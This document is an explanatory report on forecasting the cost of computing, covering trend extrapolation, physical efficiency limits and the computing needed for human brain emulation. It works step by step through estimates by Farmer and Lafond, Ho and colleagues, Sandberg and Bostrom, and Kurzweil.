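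Forecasts more than eleven years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic about progress, though few series were long enough to test this well. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) applies a similar method to wind turbines. Its cost forecasts tended to be too high instead, but the bias was small enough to be due to chance.

The selection of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which rose in cost by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out.

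### A forecast for transistors

Farmer and Lafond's record for transistors covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The average change μ is −0.50, a fall in cost of 39% a year, and K is 0.24. For a forecast thirty years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 30 + 900/37, or 54.3. Setting θ at 0.63 multiplies this by about 1.9, which gives 103. The typical error is 0.24 times the square root of 103, or about 2.4 in natural logarithms. A band of two typical errors on either side of the forecast, about 2.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each way, should contain the true cost 95% of the time.

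The table gives the same calculation for three horizons. Its last column shows when the cost would reach the forecast level if it followed the fast or slow edge of the band.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | 95% band | Forecast level reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | ±1.0 orders of magnitude (10-fold) | 6.5 to 16 years |
| 30 | 3.3 million-fold | ±2.1 orders of magnitude (125-fold) | 22 to 43 years |
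| 50 | 72 billion-fold | ±3.1 orders of magnitude (1,200-fold) | 38 to 68 years |

Transistor costs fell so fast that a 125-fold error amounts to only about ten years of progress. Costs could reach the level forecast for thirty years ahead eight years early or nearly thirteen years late. The delay can be longer than the advance because errors have more time to accumulate when costs fall slowly.

Memory chips are harder to forecast. The DRAM series has a similar trend, with μ at −0.45, but K is 0.38. Its thirty-year band is ±3.3 orders of magnitude, and the forecast level could take 18 to 59 years to arrive. Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with larger shocks, so a fast trend does not necessarily give a more precise date than a slow one.

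Only the ten-year forecast falls within the twenty years that the main test covered. The thirty-year forecast extends 1.5 times as far as that test, and the fifty-year forecast 2.5 times as far. Farmer and Lafond also ran a check with horizons of up to 73 years and reported that the results hardly changed. But each forecast needs six years of earlier data, so only five of their series are long enough to test a thirty-year forecast: transistors, DRAM, aluminium, magnesium and American milk. Beyond 34 years, the check includes only forecasts for milk, which improved by about 2% a year, and nobody has tested the method on computing at fifty years.

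### Adding other data

Wright's law, which bases forecasts on production, did only slightly better than a simple trend over time, even when Lafond and colleagues assumed that forecasters already knew future production.

Cumulative production usually grows too smoothly to add much information to a forecast. Yearly growth in DRAM production typically varied by about 25 percentage points, while growth in the total ever made varied by about 13. In practice, a forecaster would also have to predict production, which would add more error.

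Detailed data on products may not help either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For 204 measures of performance, forecasts of advances based on past advances did not improve when data on competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale were added.

M'Hamdi and Jeong studied 29 of these measures and found that progress came in bursts. They counted an advance when the best performance rose by more than about 26%, and 78% of such episodes lasted only one year. Some of this pattern arises because they recorded only new highs, so even random variation would produce flat stretches and sudden jumps. But such jumps make it risky to judge a trend from a few years of data, as with the recent burst in AI chips.

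### Breaks in the trend

In the random walk model, shocks change the cost, but the average rate of progress stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that rate. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several breaks, and argue that the errors they measured already include the effects because they tested on real histories. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

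That is reassuring about technologies on average, but much less so about any one of them. In real terms, a transistor cost about the same in 2025 as in 2020, if press estimates of TSMC's prices are right. With the transistor figures above, the random walk model forecasts a twelvefold fall in cost over five years, with about a one in a thousand chance of no fall at all. A forecaster who had noticed the slower progress of the 2010s would have been less surprised. But someone who made a thirty-year forecast during the fast period could not have adjusted for that slowdown, and the calculated error band would have been far too narrow.

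Some breaks in a trend are easier to foresee because progress depends on something that will run out. For example, Huang's law counts gains from representing numbers with fewer digits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the law's estimate of progress is nearly double the rate found when number formats are not mixed, and calls further gains from shorter numbers implausible. A forecaster who knows what has driven a trend can therefore remove a part that cannot continue, which is impossible with a statistical model fitted only to the total.

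### An exponential or an S-curve?

If progress has a ceiling, an S-curve is a better description than an exponential, but the early data cannot show where the ceiling is. The most common S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is now the level of performance, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the term in brackets is almost 1, and what remains is the equation for exponential growth.

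The table compares three curves that all stand at 1 today and are doubling about every two years.

| Years from now | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 970 | 32,000 |
| 50 | 34 million | 1,000 | 970,000 |

These curves never differ by more than 0.1% in the past. Transistor costs typically deviated from their trend by about 24% in a single year, so data that noisy could not be used to distinguish the curves. Even ten years from now, the curves would differ by only 3%. After fifty years, the exponential is 34,000 times as high as the lower S-curve. This gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude is larger than the whole random-walk error for transistors at the same horizon.

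*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) showed that even perfect data might not reveal where growth will level off. It described a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before that point, no number of error-free measurements would reveal the ceiling. If a forecaster assumed a logistic curve, software would produce a definite answer, but its precision would come from the assumption. In practice, early data mainly help to estimate the growth rate, while estimates of the ceiling depend mainly on data from after the turning point.

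S-curves fitted too early also tend to level off too soon and too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, each forecast put the turning point close to the date of the forecast, until the real turning point arrived. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. It advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling and cites a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated data to produce tables of the likely error.

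An exponential fitted to the growth of computing will miss any ceiling, and an S-curve fitted too early will probably put the ceiling too low. A better estimate has to come from outside the trend, and for computing the obvious source is physics.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means forcing it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow this reduction in disorder unless disorder increases at least as much elsewhere, and in a computer it leaves as heat. The minimum energy is

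E = kT ln 2,

where k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output does not record which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that Koomey's law would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years.

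Today's chips still use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at that limit. But ordinary transistors will stop improving well before they close that gap, because heat would keep randomly flipping bits stored with so little energy.

### The limits of ordinary chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far efficiency can rise with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all modern processors. It calculates two energy requirements for 4-bit arithmetic, which uses very little energy.

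The first use of energy is switching transistors. Reliable storage needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and Ho and colleagues allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A simple 4-bit multiplier contains about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation, so they took 30 switches per operation as the minimum. They allowed up to 3,000 to cover control circuits and other overheads.

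Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, which depends on the wires' length, their capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. Shorter wires would need less energy, but their capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years. Ho and colleagues also doubted that practical chips could run below about 0.1 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. Leakage was small enough to ignore.

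Ho and colleagues drew values at random from each range many times and combined them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is large, since one standard deviation is a factor of five either way. If efficiency keeps doubling every two to three years, a 200-fold gain over the H100 of 2022 would arrive between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s.

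A limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get, because electricity costs money. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and nothing else changed, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. If efficiency also improved 200-fold and electricity prices stayed the same, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, computing per dollar would improve by that much in about 19 years.

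Even at the slow edge of the random walk's forecast band, transistor costs fall 26,000-fold in thirty years. If computing per dollar followed the same path, it would reach about ten times the central estimate of this ceiling. The true ceiling could be 25 times higher than that estimate, which would be high enough for the slow edge of the band but not for the central forecast.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. It assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, and that each core would always need some minimum number of transistors. If past trends continued until they reached these limits, performance would plateau sometime between 2027 and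 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 GPU already performs about 0.7 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second.

The model's dates are less well supported than its general conclusion. The model bases transistor size on the names of manufacturing processes, which used to match real dimensions closely but no longer do. If transistors had shrunk from 5 nanometres to 2, about six times as many would fit in the same area, but TSMC's N2 process is only about 1.5 times as dense as N5. The names could therefore reach the size limit long before the transistors do. The model also leaves out stacked chips, and its speed measure excludes tensor cores, which have provided much of the recent improvement in AI chips.

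The model also does not forecast price. Its developers said in an online discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance* that they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expected the price of computing to level off after falling about a millionfold. That allows almost nine more doublings than the 2,300-fold limit above, or about 15 more years at the recent rate. Estimates from physics narrow the range of possible ceilings, but they still differ by more than a factor of 100.

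### What another kind of computer would have to do

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to work out the previous one, so in principle it could use less energy than the minimum required for erasure. Its circuits would also have to recover the energy stored in their transistors and wires, most of which an ordinary chip loses as heat each time it switches. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in existing chips. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs from their estimate and warned that full use of them would require substantially different hardware.

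An otherwise similar reversible chip would have to recover 99.9% of the energy in each switch to be a thousand times as efficient as the best ordinary chip. Circuits recover more energy when they switch more slowly, but at half the speed, a buyer needs twice as many chips for the same work. At the prices above, two H100s that ran at half speed and used no electricity would cost $60,000, compared with $33,000 for one ordinary H100 and its power. Reversible computing can extend the trend in speed per dollar only if chips become much cheaper than the electricity they save.

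Some of the assumptions behind the CMOS limit would also not apply to other replacements, such as optical or analogue computers. But before any of these could continue the trend, it would have to match the price of ordinary chips, which have had decades of investment.

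## How much computing would a human brain emulation need?

The computing needed depends mainly on how much biological detail an emulation must include, which nobody knows yet. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOPS. A simple model of every neuron and its signals would need about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, which the largest AI clusters already exceed in theoretical peak performance. In practice, memory would probably limit such a model before processing speed did.

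### The levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from the brain's functional modules down to quantum interactions within molecules. They give processing figures for levels 3 to 10, each of which is roughly a product:

FLOPS = number of entities × operations per entity at each step × steps per second.

An entity is anything the model has to update, such as a connection between two neurons or the concentration of a chemical in one part of a neuron.

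| Level | Entities | Operations per entity | Steps per second | FLOPS, as printed | Storage (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology (voltages and currents within neurons) | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
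| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7. Proteins and gene expression | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

Finer models need shorter time steps as well as more entities. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the brain strengthens or weakens some connections according to the order of spikes less than 5 milliseconds apart. A spiking model therefore needs about 1,000 steps a second. The channels that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model of voltages and currents needs about 10,000 steps a second.

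An emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for these add up to less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

### Spiking neurons and electrophysiology, step by step

At level 4, nearly all the work comes from the connections, or synapses.

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, which makes 10¹⁵ connections.
2. Updating a connection takes about 10 operations, so one time step takes 10¹⁶.
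3. At 1,000 steps a second, the model needs 10¹⁹ FLOPS.

The table's factors multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, ten times the printed figure of 10¹⁸. Simulating a simple spiking neuron takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond, so the brain's 10¹¹ neurons need about 10¹⁵ FLOPS, a ten-thousandth of what the connections need.

Level 5 divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches where the voltage is nearly uniform. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how membrane channels produce a spike.

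1. With about 10⁴ compartments per neuron, the brain has 10¹⁵ compartments.
2. The equations take about 1,200 operations for each millisecond of brain activity, which the table rounds to 1,000.
3. That makes 10⁶ operations per compartment per second.
4. For 10¹⁵ compartments, the model needs 10²¹ FLOPS.

The table's figure of 10²² is too high because it multiplies the 1,000 operations by 10,000 steps a second, although the 1,000 already covers a whole millisecond, or ten steps. An appendix to the same roadmap gives a figure that is too low, 1.2 × 10¹⁸, because it multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 without converting milliseconds to seconds. After both corrections, electrophysiology needs about 100 times as much computing as spiking neurons, rather than the 10,000 times implied by the printed table.

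The appendix contains a larger error about storage. It allows 14 bytes for each of the 10¹⁵ compartments, which is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, but prints 1.12 × 10²⁸, which is 100 billion times too high. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) repeats the printed number as the upper end of the roadmap's storage estimates.

The estimates for chemistry are rougher. From level 6 up, Sandberg and Bostrom's table uses ten times as many compartments as at level 5 and updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. But gene expression takes minutes to hours, and they say elsewhere that a model could update it less often. If every entity at level 7 needed only one update a second, the requirement would fall from 10²⁶ FLOPS to 10²². The true figure would be somewhere in between, since some chemical processes in neurons take less than a millisecond and others take weeks.

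### Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates

Kurzweil's best-known estimate dates from 1999. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

This is 500 times lower than the corrected figure for spiking neurons, because Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many connections and 200 calculations per second for each, compared with 10,000 from the roadmap's factors. In his 2005 book, he estimated that reproducing the brain's abilities would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and uploading a particular person would take about 10¹⁹.

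Moravec based his estimate on the retina rather than on a count of neurons. The retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do similar work, so he used them to estimate that a replacement for the retina would need about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to allow for the size of the brain, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle got between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ operations per second by the same method. When he instead calculated how many nerve signals the brain's energy supply could support, he got about 2 × 10¹⁵.

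Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size. But the retina is specialised, and engineers understand its job unusually well. Nobody can write programs to replace most other parts of the brain, so the assumption can't be checked against them.

Moravec's estimate is for a program that does the retina's job but need not model any of its cells. Scaled up to the whole brain, the estimate indicates how much computing might match the brain's abilities.

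### Matching the brain's performance

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He compared several methods, including counts of synaptic signals and comparisons with the retina. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOPS would be needed. He warned that the computer would also need enough memory and memory bandwidth, and that writing the software could be very hard.

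Figures like these are often quoted in discussions of emulation, where they can serve only as a lower limit on the computing needed. A successful emulation would perform as well as the brain it copied, so matching the brain's performance can't require more computing than emulating it. It could require much less, because a program that only has to match human abilities can use any method that works. If 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough for human performance and an emulation needs a spiking model, the emulation needs 10,000 times as much.

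### Which level is necessary?

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop. The consensus was for levels 4 to 6, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS as printed in their report. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suggested that at least the first emulations might need some features from levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who had proposed the scale of levels, thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything its neurons compute. This was a small group invited to discuss emulation, so the result is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believed.

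Any estimate based on simulating the brain at less than the finest level of detail depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking the smaller details. Computer chips have this property, since a programmer can predict what a chip will do from its logic without following individual electrons. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain also lacks it at every level of detail that is practical to simulate, emulation is not feasible.

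Some evidence favours simple models. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared single-neuron models by how many kinds of real neuron behaviour they could reproduce. His own model reproduced 21 at 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduced 19 at 1,200. But his comparison left out dendrites, the branches where most signals arrive, and counted only current entering the cell body. Sections of a dendrite can combine signals in ways that make one neuron behave like a small network. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five compartments per neuron are enough to capture this in many situations, but also mention that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

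Small details can also have large effects. Researchers have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron. About 200 chemicals help change the strength of synapses, and hormones and other signalling chemicals can change how a whole network behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that much of the synaptic chemistry may be backup for a few core functions. If so, a model with a handful of variables per synapse might replace it.

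In principle, researchers could settle the question by building models of the same animal's brain at several levels of detail and finding the coarsest one that still behaved like the animal. They would need a complete model to start from, and nobody has one for any animal, partly because no method has yet recorded every spike across a whole brain. Even a good match would not be conclusive, because models with quite different internal settings can produce the same activity.

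The tests are also limited. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, scores models of a young zebrafish on how well they predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the preceding 10 seconds. A model could do well on it and still lack whatever the fish uses to learn over several days.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet know what they can leave out. An estimate for an efficient, mature emulation may therefore be too low for the first one.

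### The estimates of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the computing needed for two kinds of model. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments described by Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Even the complex model is far coarser than the roadmap's level 5, which has 10,000 compartments per neuron.

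The full report and its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give very different estimates of the processing needed to emulate a mouse brain. The full report estimates 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or about 10¹⁴ FLOPS and one to two terabytes for all 70 million neurons. The summary gives the same memory but 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which is 50 to 100 times as much processing. For a human brain, the summary gives about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and one to three petabytes of memory.

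The difference could come from how often the model updates its synapses. A mouse has about 3,000 synapses per neuron. If the model updates each synapse every tenth of a millisecond, with three operations per update, simulating one neuron takes 90 million FLOPS and simulating the whole brain takes about 6 × 10¹⁵, which is consistent with the higher figure. An event-driven model updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At a few spikes a second, these updates take very little computing, and most of the remaining computing is for the neurons' own equations, which is consistent with the lower figure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven models need at least a hundred times less computing.

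The higher human figure agrees with the corrected result for the roadmap's level 4. This agreement is only modest support, because both calculations multiply similar synapse counts by similar amounts of computing per synapse.

Even the five-compartment model omits support cells, signalling chemicals that act across whole brain regions, and long-term changes in the synapses. Without those synaptic changes, it could not form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation without synaptic change to be like a severely confused person with amnesia. The estimates cover only running the model. Fitting it to biological data beforehand would take further computing, which Zanichelli and colleagues found too variable to estimate.

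If 10¹⁹ FLOPS is enough, the hardware already exists. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster with 100,000 H100 chips, which gave it a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic before xAI enlarged it. The 10²¹ FLOPS for full electrophysiology would take ten clusters of the original size, and level 6 would take 100,000.

### The largest simulations so far

The most detailed of the recent large simulations is a model of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It runs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes in total, according to GEN. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers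 detailed mouse brain simulation*.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Patch of cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 5,900 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 |
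| Mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 |

Neuron count alone is a poor guide to progress. The 2006 model had more than twice as many neurons as the 2025 mouse model, but it modeled each neuron with six compartments and ran much more slowly. The mouse model tracks voltages and the flow of charged atoms through many compartments along each neuron's branches, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. That puts it close to the roadmap's level 5.

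The model is still not an emulation of a mouse's cortex. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in comparable detail is one cubic millimetre, so most of the model's individual connections cannot have come from a scan. The Allen Institute also describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state, which is much easier to simulate than a mouse's behaviour. Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain now look technically possible, but that realistic ones would need far more experimental data and model building.

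The human-scale models are less constrained by biology. The 2021 cerebellum model has connections drawn at random from bell-shaped distributions based on anatomical studies. In a test of the reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, one type of neuron in the model fired 50 to 80 times a second. Animal studies have found rates anywhere from 20 to 100, a range so wide that many wrong models could match it.

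The Digital Twin Brain, which ran on about 14,000 GPUs, had the full human count of 86 billion neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses. Estimates for a real brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, so it had less than half the lowest estimate.

These simulations also show that counting operations can underestimate the hardware needed. The K computer had a peak speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS and simulated the cerebellum 578 times slower than real time, so running it in real time would have taken a peak speed of about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Scaling that up to 10¹⁵ synapses gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, over 100 times the theoretical figure for spiking neurons. The scaling probably exaggerates, because the model had only about 80 synapses per neuron and must have used much of its computation on the neurons rather than the synapses. But computers also run well below their peak speed because their processors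 have to wait for data.

### Why memory may run out first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that processing speed would be a harder problem than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main hardware limits on emulating a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the links between chips. Much of the change is due to the memory wall, the growing gap between processing speed and memory. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer of 2024, has 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

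An H100 chip performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 10,000 of them would supply 10¹⁹ FLOPS if they never had to wait for data. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation that needed one to three petabytes would take 12,500 to 37,500 chips.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit if the model updates everything at every step.

1. At 3.3 trillion bytes per second, an H100 can read 330 million bytes from memory in a tenth of a millisecond.
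2. That is 0.4% of what it can store, so reading its whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds.
3. If the model must do this for every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, it runs at least 240 times slower than real time.
4. To keep up, each chip could hold only 330 million bytes, and one petabyte would need three million chips.

Event-driven models avoid most of this reading. Neurons in human recordings often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, so the model would need to read a typical synapse only a few times a second. Reading 80 gigabytes four times a second takes only a tenth of an H100's bandwidth, although chips read scattered data less efficiently than data stored in order. Memory capacity would then be the limit again. The method works less well for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously between spikes, and for densely connected, highly active networks.

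The links between chips are a separate problem, because a neuron can connect to thousands of others elsewhere in the machine. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that delays in these links, along with memory bandwidth, limited every type of neuron model it examined. Better programming can help. One team simulated eight million simple neurons on 4,096 processors at a tenth of real speed, partly by combining all the spikes sent between the same two nodes into one message.

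Izhikevich fitted his brain-sized network of 2005 onto 27 processors by working out its connections from a rule each time the program needed them, instead of storing them. An emulation can't save memory this way, because it has to reproduce the connections of one particular brain, which follow no such rule. In the roadmap's level 4, the record of which neuron each synapse connects to takes up half of the eight petabytes.

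An emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would need a thousandth of the arithmetic per second and a thousandth of the bandwidth, but just as much memory, because the computer would still have to store the entire emulated brain.

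## How is an emulation date worked out from a hardware trend?

The emulation date is the first year in which a given budget would buy enough computing power to run the emulation if the hardware trend continued. The calculation is simple, but different inputs have given dates for emulating a human brain as far apart as 2019 and 2115.

### The formula

Let C be the computing power required, in FLOPS, and B the budget in dollars. Let P₀ be the price-performance in the starting year t₀, in FLOPS per dollar, and D the number of years price-performance takes to grow tenfold (the decade time).

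1. In year t, a dollar buys P₀ × 10^((t − t₀)/D) FLOPS.
2. The budget buys B times as much, and the emulation becomes affordable when that equals C.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C/(B × P₀)).

The fraction C/(B × P₀) is the computing required divided by the computing the budget buys in the starting year. If the budget buys a ten-thousandth of what is required, the base-10 logarithm of the fraction is 4, and the emulation date is four decade times (periods of tenfold improvement) after the starting year.

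Early versions of the method were used to predict when human-level machines would arrive, rather than emulations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the method to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1970 he combined an estimate of 10¹² neurons in the brain with the trend towards smaller components, and predicted an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. In 1998 Moravec used his comparison with the retina to predict that affordable hardware matching the brain's performance would probably arrive in the 2020s.

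### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil expected the decade time itself to shrink, so his dates come from his fitted curve instead of a fixed D. The curve gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

1. The logarithm of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 16.3, so 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) must equal 27.3.
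2. Dividing by 6 gives 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) = 4.55.
3. Then (Y − 1900)/100 = ln 4.55 / ln 3.4 = 1.238, and Y is 2023.8.

For a brain to cost one cent, $1,000 must buy 100,000 of them, or 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second. The curve reaches that level in 2037. Kurzweil also gave dates for the capacity of the whole human race, which he took to be ten billion brains. The last column of the table shows when each milestone would arrive if growth stayed at the curve's 2001 rate, tenfold about every four years.

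| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | Date on his curve | Date at the 2001 growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2023.8 | 2027.3 |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2037.6 | 2047.1 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2049.3 | 2066.9 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2059.6 | 2086.7 |

Acceleration makes the first date less than four years earlier and the last date 27 years earlier. So someone who doubts the law of accelerating returns could still accept a date close to 2023, if computing per dollar kept growing as fast as Kurzweil believed it was growing in 2001.

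The 2023 date applies to a machine with the brain's capacity, which is less than an emulation of a particular person would need. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains that Kurzweil's higher estimate, made in 2005, multiplies 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations for each. On the 2001 curve, $1,000 buys that capacity, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, in 2031. Kurzweil argued that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years, and on this curve he was right, since a tenfold error shifts a date in the 2020s by about three years.

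Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. But he fitted the formula that produces his dates to twentieth-century machines, and it has no jump in 2000 to reflect a hundredfold saving. If the curve does include that saving, ordinary calculations would not reach brain capacity for $1,000 until 2029. If it doesn't, his date for neural-network calculations should have been 2017.

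### The roadmap's two columns

Sandberg and Bostrom give two dates for each level of detail, both labelled as the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The more cautious date comes from extrapolating the price of commodity (off-the-shelf) computers, and the other comes from extrapolating the trend in supercomputers.

The commodity trend is based on John McCallum's price record, in which instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Emulation needs floating-point arithmetic, which had improved slightly more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that FLOPS grew as the 0.88 power of instructions per second, so a tenfold increase in FLOPS per dollar took about 6.4 years (5.6/0.88). They put the starting point at 2.33 million FLOPS per dollar in 2007.

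For a model of spiking neurons, which the roadmap puts at 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the calculation runs as follows.

1. In 2007, $1 million buys 2.33 × 10¹² FLOPS.
2. The shortfall is a factor of about 430,000, whose logarithm is 5.63.
3. Multiplying 5.63 by 6.36 (the unrounded decade time) gives 35.8 years, so the date is 2042.

An emulation at the electrophysiology level needs four more powers of ten, since its requirement is listed as 10²² FLOPS. That adds 25 years and gives a date of 2068. The same formula reproduces every other date in the commodity column.

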